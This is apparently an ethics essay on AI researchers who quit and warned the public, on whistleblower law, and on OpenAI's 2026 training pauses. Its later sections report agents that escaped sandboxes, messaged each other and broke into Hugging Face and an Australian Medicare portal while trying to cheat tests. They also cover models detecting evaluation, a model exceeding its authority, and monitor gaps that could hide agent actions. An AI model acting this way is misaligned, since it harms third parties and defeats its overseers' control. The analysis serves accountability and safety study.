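Google could have given the next supplier on Project Maven a list of the software's known errors. A researcher who leaves an AI company can hand over less, because the company owns her results and her contract usually forbids her to share them. Several researchers have still resigned since 2023 and warned the public about the technology they worked on. Most offered opinions rather than secrets, so it's unclear how far they met a duty to warn, or what duties they still had afterwards.

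### Hinton and the right to warn

Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent the methods behind today's AI systems, left Google in May 2023 after about ten years there. He said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how that would affect Google, which he thought had acted very responsibly. He told The New York Times that he consoled himself with the normal excuse, that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't. This is the argument from replaceability, but he called it an excuse, so he presumably didn't find it very convincing.

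People who left OpenAI the following year had more complaints about their employer. Jan Leike led its work on *alignment*, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. When he resigned in May 2024, he complained that "shiny products" had come before safety (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He went on to similar research at Anthropic. That month the public learned that OpenAI had made departing employees promise never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had refused to sign, helped expose this, and OpenAI dropped the requirement.

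In June 2024 eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from other firms published a letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. William Saunders, one of the former employees, said the companies were not acting in the public interest, according to an Atlantic article excerpted in beSpacific's *OpenAI Is Just Facebook Now*. The signatories pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report something illegal, while many of the risks that worried them broke no law. They asked AI companies to commit themselves to four things:

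- not forbidding criticism about risks, or punishing it by withholding money that people have earned;
- giving current and former staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation;
- letting them raise concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not retaliating against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

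The last request is the boldest because it puts the duty to warn above a promise of secrecy, though only as a last resort. Similarly, an engineer should write to the owner of a dam before she writes to a newspaper.

### The resignations of 2026

Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI on 9 February 2026 because it had started showing advertisements in ChatGPT. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reports that she had spent two years there, guiding safety policies and shaping how the company built and priced its models. In a New York Times essay explaining her decision, she wrote that she doesn't think advertising is wrong in itself. But users have told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs, and she worries that advertisers could use this information to manipulate them. OpenAI promised to label the advertisements and keep them from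 influencing answers. Hitzig expects the company to stop keeping such promises once its income depends on advertising, according to Tech Brew (2026).

Her warning was unusually easy to act on. She named a hazard, explained how it would cause harm, and suggested what might prevent it. Tangermann's *Another OpenAI Researcher Just Quit in Disgust* quotes her call for "structures" that would neither exclude people from these tools nor manipulate them. She also did not need to reveal any secrets, because OpenAI had announced the advertisements itself.

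Jacob Coxon gave a much broader warning. He worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns its basic abilities from huge amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. On 8 September he announced his resignation on the social network X. He wrote that both companies were racing towards *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than any human, and "gambling with our lives". He said that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives use calmer words in public than in private. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he also urged other staff to rethink their work.

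Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. When he said that neither company was acting responsibly, he was objecting to the race itself. He thought a private company shouldn't take such a gamble for everyone, however carefully it worked, and that pressure to race would eventually make it cut corners.

Coxon rejects the label "whistleblower" because he revealed no company secrets and only repeated in public what researchers say to each other, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. Fortune (2026) counted at least four times since 2023 that more senior people had given much the same warning. Coxon added testimony about what his colleagues believe, which outsiders can't easily find out.

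Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to ABC11's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Within days, the heads of rival AI companies said they supported slowing down. Coxon wasn't solely responsible, because OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems in July, and more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed a letter that month calling for ways to slow AI development. He accepted that his resignation alone wouldn't slow the race, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. But he was hopeful that American companies could agree on a pace, according to the Croatian translation of his posts in Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*.

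Bilal Chughtai, who had worked on alignment at Google DeepMind, announced his resignation on LinkedIn the following week. Unlike Coxon, he was describing his own field. He wrote that researchers have only a rudimentary understanding of how to train AI systems whose goals match ours, and that AI's abilities are improving much faster. According to Asianet Newsable, he asked companies to coordinate, end their "manic race" and leave time to deal with the risks.

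David Robinson probably knew more about OpenAI's safety decisions than any of the others. He spent three and a half years there, led the writing of safety reports for 12 major releases, and helped draft the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for judging whether a model is too risky to release (Voice of Sikkim, *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*). In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, he argued that OpenAI's method of releasing systems, finding problems and then improving its safeguards "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are growing as the systems become more capable (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He wants AI companies to run more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slower planning.

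Robinson thinks that the company's culture is at fault, that new rules alone therefore won't fix the problem, and that stronger incentives for safety have to come from outside. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down, and that it is improving its security and monitoring. Robinson's evidence included the July break-in, which was already public, but his judgement is still valuable because he had watched the same process twelve times and had written many of the documents meant to reassure everyone else.

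### Sharma's plan to become invisible

Hitzig, Coxon, Chughtai and Robinson all used their departures to argue for something. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic and also left on 9 February, said he would withdraw from public view.

In *Why I Left Anthropic*, which includes his farewell letter to colleagues, Mrinank Sharma says he studied why AI assistants flatter their users, built defences against people using AI for bioterrorism, and wrote one of the first AI safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use). He wrote that "the world is in peril" from AI, bioweapons and a series of connected crises, and that people at Anthropic constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. He hoped to study poetry and practise "courageous speech". According to PC Gamer, he added on X that he would move back to Britain and become "invisible for a period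 of time".

Gizmodo mocked the plan by asking whether he would blow the whistle or campaign against reckless uses of AI, then quoting his remark about poetry. Tech Brew compared him to Albert Einstein, who said he would have become a watchmaker if he had known the part he would play in creating the atomic bomb. But Einstein spent his last years campaigning against nuclear weapons, and one of the last documents he signed was the 1955 manifesto that led to the Pugwash Conferences.

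Sharma's conduct is easier to defend than his critics allowed. His role duty ended when he left. Much of his work had been on defences, which he could leave running under colleagues who understood them. Because those colleagues were still at work, his duty from capacity was weaker too, and people under that duty may still rest. He also promised readers that they would hear from him soon, so he may have meant only to take a break.

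The weak point is Sharma's letter. If he had seen Anthropic set safety aside, the people at risk, or at least someone able to investigate, needed to know roughly what had happened. Telling them the world is in peril gives them nothing to check or do. If he had seen only the ordinary compromises of a busy company, he had little to disclose, but his wording was more alarming than it should have been. Either way, he owed a clearer statement, as far as his contract allowed. I don't think his duty to warn also required him to spend his life campaigning instead of writing poems.

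In late August, Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, where he can still use what he knows. He has publicly warned that humanity may not survive the AI race.

### The researchers who agreed and stayed

After Coxon resigned, two senior Anthropic researchers confirmed some of his claims and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of that happening within the next decade at above 10 percent. He believes Anthropic is trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one.

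The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that this was a personal estimate and that many serious researchers give a far lower figure. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk at 70 percent without regulation or a coordinated slowdown, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*. Such a wide gap between two insiders suggests that people don't learn the right number by working at an AI company. Insiders do know whether their company has a plan, though, and Hubinger is a very good witness on that question.

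Samuel Marks leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing AI systems. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Marks posted "in a personal capacity". Marks wrote that more senior employees tend to be more worried, and that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He said researchers have methods that can "nudge" AI systems towards better behaviour, but no reliable way to align them.

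Hubinger and Marks made Coxon's account much harder to dismiss, because neither had a resignation to explain and both could still see the systems every day. In the terms introduced with Rotblat's case, they used voice without exit. But they still work for a company that, by their own account, is helping to build something that could kill everyone. Their research is meant to reduce that danger, which gives them a better reason to stay than Coxon had while he was training the models. Whether that reason is good enough depends partly on whether they can affect what Anthropic does.

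### Collins on disavowal

Most employees can't affect much. The philosopher Stephanie Collins asks what they should do when their organisation does wrong. In *Who Does Wrong When an Organisation Does Wrong?*, she starts from the claim that an organisation can do wrong even if none of its current members has done wrong.

She gives the example of a committee of three deciding whether a lecturer deserves tenure, a permanent job. He must be good enough at teaching, research and service. One member thinks he fails at teaching, another at research, and the third at service. A majority therefore thinks he passes each test, but all three vote against him. Suppose this result is unjust, and discussion beforehand would have prevented it, but the rules didn't require any. Then the committee has wronged him, even though every member voted honestly.

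Members often feel implicated in such wrongs, and Collins wants to explain why they might be right to. Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. When a member acts *within and because of* her role, the organisation itself acts, at least in one respect.
2. So if she could use her role to disavow the organisation's wrong and doesn't, the organisation in one respect fails to disavow it.
3. That failure is a further wrong, on top of the original one.
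4. A member who allows it to happen does wrong herself.
5. So she ought to disavow the original wrong, within and because of her role.

An organisation can disavow its conduct in one respect and endorse it in another, just as a vegan can want bacon and also want not to harm animals. So a member can meet her duty even if the leadership ignores her. Collins thinks disavowal matters because the organisation is better for having some part that opposes what it did, even if this doesn't prevent the wrong or make up for it.

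The phrase "within and because of" sets two conditions. A member acts *within* her role if her organisation approves of people in her position doing what she does. She acts *because of* her role if it is her reason for acting. A lecturer who meets students outside office hours, and would do so whatever her university wanted, satisfies only the first condition. A lecturer who strikes over her workload satisfies only the second.

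Collins also says that the duty doesn't apply to employees whose jobs leave no room for dissent, and that it doesn't require unlimited sacrifice, though it can require more when the wrong is worse. Disavowal doesn't clear people who helped with the wrong, or who joined or stayed knowing that the organisation would probably do wrong.

### Whether a personal post counts

By these definitions, Marks's post is probably not a disavowal. He separated it from his role by saying that he wasn't speaking for Anthropic. Readers believed him partly because of his job, but that doesn't make the post an authorized part of it.

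Hubinger comes closer. He wrote "we", and describing the state of alignment research is plausibly part of what Anthropic wants its head of alignment science to do. He could still fail the second half of the test, if he would have spoken up whatever the company wanted. The bigger difficulty is that he didn't oppose Anthropic's conduct. He confirmed the danger and then said that the company was doing its best, which is a frank admission but hardly a disavowal. (If he is right that Anthropic is behaving as well as it can, there may be no wrong to disavow. Coxon would disagree.)

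Collins considers the objection that citizens who share their state's basic aims may be unable to fully disavow the means it uses. The objection fits Anthropic well, because an employee who wants her company to build powerful AI before less careful rivals may be unable to disavow the race. Collins answers that someone can support an aim and reject a particular way of pursuing it. That seems right, but the employee has to say how her company could get there first without racing, or she has rejected very little.

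An employee who wants to meet Collins's standard has better options than a personal post. Robinson could have objected in the safety reports he was writing, if OpenAI gave him that much freedom. Sharma wrote two internal documents, one on strengthening the company's safety mission through transparency and accountability. Collins says citizens must disavow in public, because a citizen's role doesn't extend to private thoughts. But much of an employee's role takes place inside the company, so an internal memo might be enough. Depending on what the documents say, Sharma may have disavowed more than Coxon did.

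Disavowing a project and warning the public about it are different duties, so a memo that almost nobody reads can be a better disavowal than a post that reaches 100 million people. A memo can put opposition on the organisation's own record even if it protects no one outside. Marks's post did much more to warn the public, and he could both write a memo and publish the post.

### What disavowal asks of people who leave

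Collins writes only about current members. People who have resigned no longer have a role to act within, so their duty to disavow lapses. By her account, those who never fulfilled that duty while employed have still done wrong. This gives employees a reason to object before they leave. Alex Turner, who proposed other terms for Google's Pentagon contract before he resigned from DeepMind, also rallied more than 250 employees behind a petition, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World*.

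A resignation letter might count as a person's last act as a member. Sharma addressed his to colleagues and shared it before going in to work on his final day. But a company rarely authorizes a public resignation as part of anyone's job, so the letter probably fails the first half of Collins's test.

Coxon's larger problem is his past contribution, which disavowal was never meant to address. He contributed to OpenAI's GPT-4o, and a friend had tried to persuade him to leave pretraining because it could be dangerous for the world. He moved to safety research only a week before he resigned. Leaving ended his contribution, but what he had already built remained, so he still had a duty to warn people because of his part in building it. His public posts did much to meet that duty. Anthropic could easily replace him as a researcher, but nobody else had managed to warn so many people.

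### Dobel's grounds for resigning

In *The Ethics of Resigning* (1999), the political scientist J. Patrick Dobel asked instead when people ought to leave public office at all. He argued that someone who takes an office promises to carry out its duties. To keep that promise, she must still be personally capable of making and honouring such commitments, competent at the work, and effective enough for her work to matter. If any of these conditions fails, she has a strong moral reason to resign. Dobel also thought that being willing to resign helps people keep their integrity in office and can give them leverage.

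The AI researchers mostly appealed to the first and last of these grounds. Coxon described a persistent "feeling of impending doom", and Sharma wanted to work in a way that felt fully in his integrity. Hitzig thought OpenAI might have lost interest in the problems she had joined to work on. Robinson thinks the pressure for safety must come from outside, which implies that people inside can't achieve enough. Hubinger can also appeal to effectiveness, but as a reason to stay.

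Dobel was writing about officials, who answer to the public. A researcher's promise is mainly to her employer, so she should find it easier to leave. But safety researchers also take on something like a public office when outsiders rely on their reports, as people relied on Robinson's. If such a researcher can no longer do the job honestly or with any effect, staying may be worse than leaving, because people still take reassurance from her name.

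It is difficult for a researcher to judge her own effectiveness from inside a company. If she has a large salary and shares about to gain in value, she can nearly always believe that she will have more influence next year. It would help to decide in advance what she expects to change and by when, and to resign if it hasn't. Dobel's grounds cover only when she should leave, and what she owes afterwards depends on her other duties.

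### What stops leavers from saying more

Contracts are the most obvious limit on what departing researchers can disclose. Sharma wrote that he would have liked to share his two documents but confidentiality agreements prevented him. The documents may contain the detail his letter lacked. Around the time Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI confirmed that it had parted ways with three people for breaking its rules on handling sensitive information, after The Wall Street Journal reported that it had dismissed three safety researchers. TechCrunch reported no connection with Robinson's departure, according to Bot Mutiny, but anyone still at the company would have noticed that the three had left.

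Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing a detailed account of how to defeat a model's safeguards could help people misuse it. But agreements written to protect trade secrets also cover evidence that a company is ignoring a danger. A researcher who resigns and wants to stay within the law therefore tends to speak in general terms, and critics then complain that she has offered no evidence.

Shares are another limit. OpenAI gave up its threat to take back shares that people had already earned, but the commentator Gwern wrote that as of July 2025 it could still bar former staff from ever selling them. Even without such a threat, people who leave with shares lose money if their warning works. Coxon avoided this at Anthropic by resigning two months before he would have owned any of its shares. That makes him more believable, particularly as Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation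 that could approach $2 trillion. He still had shares in OpenAI, its main rival, though he criticised both companies and has since pledged to donate his equity, according to Zvi's *AI #195*.

Researchers who resign also lose access to the models, and their knowledge soon goes out of date. Coxon told Axios that models now detect when people are testing them, and that this is "just a daily fact" of working with them. He could say so in September because he had been working with them the week before. In a year he will have to rely on what companies publish. A specific warning is therefore most useful in the first few months, which is another reason to doubt Sharma's decision to begin with a period of silence.

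Critics may also question who is behind a warning. Coxon said he decided to leave on his own and then took advice from friends and AI safety campaigners. Some opponents called his exit part of a plot to win regulations that favour the biggest companies. Robinson disclosed that he had hired a public relations firm but said the decision to speak was his alone. We can't judge from this help whether the warnings are true, but both men were sensible to be open about it.

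### The whistleblower protection in SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars developers of the most advanced AI models from using a rule or contract to stop certain employees from reporting dangers, and from retaliating against those who do. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a *catastrophic risk*. This is roughly a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve particular dangers, such as help with making a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control.

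The law addresses one complaint from the 2024 letter by protecting people who report a danger even if nobody has broken any other law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on what they are doing about the report.

But the Act protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Robinson and Sharma probably qualified. Coxon probably didn't for most of his time at Anthropic, although someone training a model may be the first to notice that it has become dangerous. Even employees who qualify are protected only when they report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company who have authority over them or can investigate the problem, so a post on X or an essay in The Atlantic isn't covered.

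SB 53 doesn't mention former employees. A former employee could argue that a contract that unlawfully silenced her while she worked for the company can't bind her afterwards. She should also be able to sue if the company dismissed her for a report she made as an employee. If she first contacts the attorney general a month after leaving, her position is much less certain, and a court would have to decide whether she still counts as an employee. The European Union's Whistleblower Directive expressly covers people whose job has ended. American trade-secret law lets anyone, including former employees, pass a secret to the government in confidence, but only to report a suspected violation of the law.

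A safety researcher who intends to resign should therefore report what she knows before her last day. The Act had been in force for more than five weeks when Sharma left Anthropic. If his two documents described a substantial danger of the kind the Act covers, he could have sent them to the attorney general while still employed, even if his confidentiality agreement prohibited it.

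## OpenAI's pauses and its shelved model in 2026

A company that pauses its AI work has fewer excuses for leaving its other duties undone than a researcher who resigns. The researcher loses access to the models that worried her, but the company keeps the models, the records and the staff who understand them. OpenAI stopped parts of its work several times between July and September 2026, mostly because its own AI systems had got into places they weren't allowed. It also cancelled the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model.

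### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI tests how well its models can attack software to learn which safeguards they need before release. It runs the tests in *sandboxes*, isolated virtual computers meant to keep a model away from other systems. In July 2026 the sandboxes failed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, reached the internet and exchanged messages with each other, although OpenAI had allowed neither. On 10 July they began breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

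The agents were trying to cheat on the test, but the break-in did not improve their scores. Most of them already had the answer they needed and carried on because they had wrongly concluded that the grading software would also check how they had found it.

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. By then it had reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's monitoring detected suspicious activity on 19 July. Its staff connected this to the break-in the next day, and the company told the public on 21 July. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release had done most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it sells, had played a smaller part.

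OpenAI told Hugging Face soon after it knew, but it could have known much sooner. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent using a message board and instances of forbidden internet access. In early July, the agents overloaded a shared service, and security staff closed some of the gaps the agents had been using. The leaders in charge didn't know about the message board, and the tests soon resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. OpenAI also had software that monitors models' written reasoning, but wasn't running it on these tests. The company now thinks the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

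It is hard to say when a company in this position knows about a hazard. The people who saw the signs in May may not have understood them, and the people who could have stopped the tests hadn't seen them. Either group might have an honest excuse, but the company's is much weaker because it decides how its staff report problems and who hears about them. Like the chemical companies that report to the EPA, it needs a proper procedure for passing warnings up, and OpenAI concedes that weaknesses in its own procedure contributed to the break-in. Restarting the tests in July without the monitoring looks negligent in Feinberg's sense.

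### What the August pause covered

On 20 July OpenAI shut down a service that it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. It also stopped running its most capable models on research tasks that let them execute code or use internet-connected tools, and then restored this work in stages. It quarantined the research model's *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone would need to run it.

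On 7 August OpenAI slowed work on a different model, Astra, because it might be able to attack well-defended computer systems without human help, an ability that OpenAI's safety rules class as "Critical". Astra had taken no part in the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that a White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the government about the delay.

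OpenAI disclosed its best-known pause on 18 August in a post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. This kind of training rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. OpenAI's largest planned training run remained on hold. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that the company had always promised to act if it felt that models' abilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment" (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

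The two-week pause only loosely matched the break-in. It covered the training of models that OpenAI planned to release, whereas the break-in happened during testing of a model it didn't plan to release. The stops in late July addressed the hazard more directly. Pausing training still made sense, because OpenAI found that agents had probed their surroundings more and more often during a training run that contributed to the research model. Training had apparently rewarded the habit that later caused the break-in.

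A duty from contribution first requires OpenAI to stop adding to the danger, and the pause did that for the training it covered. It did not affect GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers kept using. OpenAI says customers get a version with more protection. In its tests, models tried to compromise the surrounding systems over 100 times less often when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. That is a decent reason to keep selling the model, though it rests on OpenAI's own tests.

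The pause also gave OpenAI's engineers time to isolate its research systems better and to monitor more of what its models did. The company wrote that this came at great cost. Experts told Fortune that the computing for the investigation alone had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026).

OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August. *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company had first introduced new safety and security requirements, and that it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. It also reports a test that tempted models to attack nearby security systems instead of solving a very hard problem. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56 percent of cases, and Astra never tried.

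This was better than pausing until a set date, because OpenAI had changed something before it resumed. But it did only part of what a justified pause requires, because it had never published how much evidence would be enough and it judged the evidence itself. Its closest rival, Anthropic, hadn't stopped, and had argued on 14 August that it needn't pause its most capable models if it followed its own safeguards.

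### The wider pause in September

About three weeks after the restart, another OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI contained it and then announced a plan to "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Inference means running a trained model, so this pause covered everyday internal use as well as testing. The August announcement had mostly left both to separate measures.

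OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after an 11-day pause, but didn't announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the pause, it had teams of agents try to escape from its systems. They succeeded by using flaws that nobody at the company had known about, which OpenAI fixed before restarting. It also reported a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data, whose developers then released a safer version.

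The September escape probably shows both that the August safeguards were too weak and that the new monitoring worked, since OpenAI caught the model and contained it. The company made better use of the second pause, which it spent attacking its own defences. As a result, people who had never heard of its research models now have safer software. According to an OpenAI statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company's agents hadn't found an easy route to the internet that would also hide their activity from its monitors.

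Outsiders have had to take much of this on trust. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected the safeguards on its released products, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes. A company can make its work safe without anyone checking, but the people at risk have little reason to feel safe until someone does.

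### The Medicare portal and the duty to tell

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI reviewed billions of earlier training and test runs to see what else its agents had done. It found other intrusions, including at least four on Australian government sites. The intrusion with the fullest public record involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. In November a minister released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it to parliament, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from them.

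Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one government body, so it broke into a statistics portal belonging to another, Services Australia, and took non-public data from there. The data were totals, not patients' records, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026), and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen anything personal. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia at an address the public can use to report security flaws. Staff checked that inbox once a day and began dealing with the email the following afternoon.

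OpenAI didn't know about the intrusion for the first 54 days, partly because it hadn't monitored every training run in which models used tools. An agent loose on the live internet without the usual safeguards fairly obviously needs watching, so this ignorance doesn't fully excuse the company. But reviewing old runs was the right way to correct it, and many companies wouldn't have looked.

For the next 29 days, OpenAI knew about the intrusion but didn't tell Services Australia. The portal still had the flaw, and someone with worse intentions could have found it. The agency couldn't repair a flaw it hadn't heard of, or check whether anyone else had used it. OpenAI had caused the intrusion and was apparently the only one that knew of it, so its duty to warn the agency came from both contribution and capacity. It was in a similar position to the couple in the Worcester warehouse, who started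 a fire by accident and had a working telephone, although nobody's life was in danger here.

The best defence of the delay is the size of the review. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September, and Prokerala's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) reports that the company was working through roughly 50 petabytes of data. OpenAI would have needed time to work out what had happened, and false alarms would have wasted other people's time. A month still seems far too long, because a two-line private message on 12 August would have let the agency take the portal offline while OpenAI checked the details.

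OpenAI has also shown that it can report intrusions faster. It later told the state government of New South Wales about another one within 48 hours. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, credited this to new alarms that go off when a model under test uses the internet unexpectedly. Those alarms explain why OpenAI noticed sooner, but not the month's delay in the Medicare case, which came after it had noticed.

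The choice of address is easier to defend. A security researcher who finds a flaw in a government website would normally write to that inbox. But OpenAI was admitting to an intrusion, and an email about a "security vulnerability" can look like a routine tip from a stranger. OpenAI did say what the model had done, and it offered the agency a briefing. For something this serious, the sender should also make sure that a person has read the message, much as an engineer who writes to a dam's owner ought to telephone if she hears nothing. The government was slow too. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials didn't hear about the intrusion until nine days after OpenAI's email, and OpenAI isn't to blame for that delay.

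In October Kwon told a parliamentary committee in Sydney that OpenAI's response was not good enough. He was right, and the admission matters, but it doesn't undo the delay. By September OpenAI had told the agency roughly what it needed to know, but it had breached its duty to do so promptly. The later explanation and apology fall under the new duty that follows a breach.

The law required very little of this. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they currently decide for themselves whether to report such incidents and would welcome a rule, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*. On 10 November Australia's government called OpenAI's disclosure inadequate and accepted all the recommendations of an urgent review. It plans to make companies report cyber incidents and cases where AI systems don't behave as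 intended. A new regulator would be able to impose large fines. The government wants to put a bill to parliament in 2027, so for now the duty is mostly moral.

### Whether OpenAI abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, near the end of the September pause, Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authority.

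Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called the first Astra its most aligned model yet, partly because it was much better at staying within its authorised scope. The newer version fell short in that same respect, so good behaviour in one version evidently doesn't guarantee it in the next, even when the same company trains both.

OpenAI reportedly kept the base model for further training. A *base model* is the model produced by pretraining, the stage that Coxon worked on. Later stages, including reinforcement learning, turn it into an assistant or an agent. OpenAI can therefore discard the later training and redo it from the same base model.

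Whether this counts as abandoning the model depends on which part of it was dangerous. If the later training taught GPT-6.1 Astra to exceed its authority, a fresh attempt from the same base might be safe. OpenAI's findings about the Hugging Face research model partly support this, because rule-breaking rose during reinforcement learning. If the tendency comes from the base, any model OpenAI builds on it may behave the same way. Much of a model's knowledge about attacking computers is probably also in the base, and a thief could use it even if the finished product behaves well.

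So OpenAI has abandoned a release, but if it is still training the base, it hasn't abandoned the project. It is closer to someone who postpones, and following New York's rule on accomplices, we might ask what it intends to go back to. If it retrains the base until the fault is gone, it isn't planning to release the same hazard later, as it would be if it only waited for the headlines to pass and gave the model a new name. We can't tell which it is doing until OpenAI shows that the fault is gone.

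### What OpenAI owes for a model on the shelf

The engineer whose dam exists only on paper has little left to do after she stops, but a shelved model already exists, and people or other programs can run it. The Hugging Face break-in is the best evidence that this matters, since OpenAI never intended to release the model behind most of it. Shelving a model protects potential customers more than it protects everyone else.

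OpenAI's first remaining duty is security. It has to prevent other people from stealing the weights, and prevent the model itself, or any other agents OpenAI runs, from copying them. The second danger is plausible, because agents gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters in July. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) asked companies to be able to stop both kinds of theft before AI can rapidly improve itself to catastrophic levels. They expected most companies to need years of work to be able to do this.

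OpenAI also has a duty to disclose some of what it found, because other companies train models in similar ways and may be about to release one with the same fault. A useful notice would describe the kind of task on which GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its authority, how often it did so, and which tests revealed it. OpenAI could leave out details that would help someone attack computers, and send those privately to the government and other developers. Clymer and colleagues want developers to tell their home governments quickly about potentially catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. A model's tendency to exceed its authority may not be catastrophic, but it is much more dangerous if the model can break into well-defended systems.

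OpenAI should also limit how it reuses GPT-6.1 Astra. Employees may want to use a capable model for their own work even if customers can't have it, and engineers may want to train other models on its output, which could pass the fault on. OpenAI should keep the model away from tools and the internet unless it is closely monitored, and should test anything built from it for the same fault. Deleting the weights would remove most of these risks, but it would also destroy evidence that investigators might need, so it may be better to lock the model away first and delete it later.

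Current law requires some of this. California's SB 53, which also protects some AI employees who report dangers, makes large developers publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover how they secure the weights of unreleased models, so security is the duty with the clearest legal backing. The framework must also cover catastrophic risks from the company's own use of its models.

SB 53 does much less to make OpenAI disclose what it found. A developer has to publish a report on a new model when it releases the model, so it doesn't have to publish one for a model it shelves. Developers must also send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, so officials may learn something if OpenAI keeps using GPT-6.1 Astra, but the public may not. The EU AI Act mostly regulates models that companies put on the market and excludes those they use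 only for research and development beforehand, so it probably adds little to these disclosure requirements.

Neither law has a specific rule on what a company may do with a model it has shelved. In May, OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit both laws (OpenAI, 2026). The framework applies to models the company has released, and only "in some cases" to models it uses internally, where the risk comes from a model getting round human oversight. A model that exceeds its authority might well be such a case, but the framework leaves that judgement to OpenAI.

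### Who holds the evidence for a stop

In September OpenAI restated its promise to slow or stop work on systems that "we find ourselves unable to sufficiently safeguard". That wording lets OpenAI decide whether it must stop, even though it wants to continue. In the same month OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases, like the one Sharma wrote at Anthropic, before frontier training continues. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe such cases as arguments about deploying a system in a given context. A safety case for training would have to show that a model can't do serious harm while the company is still working on it.

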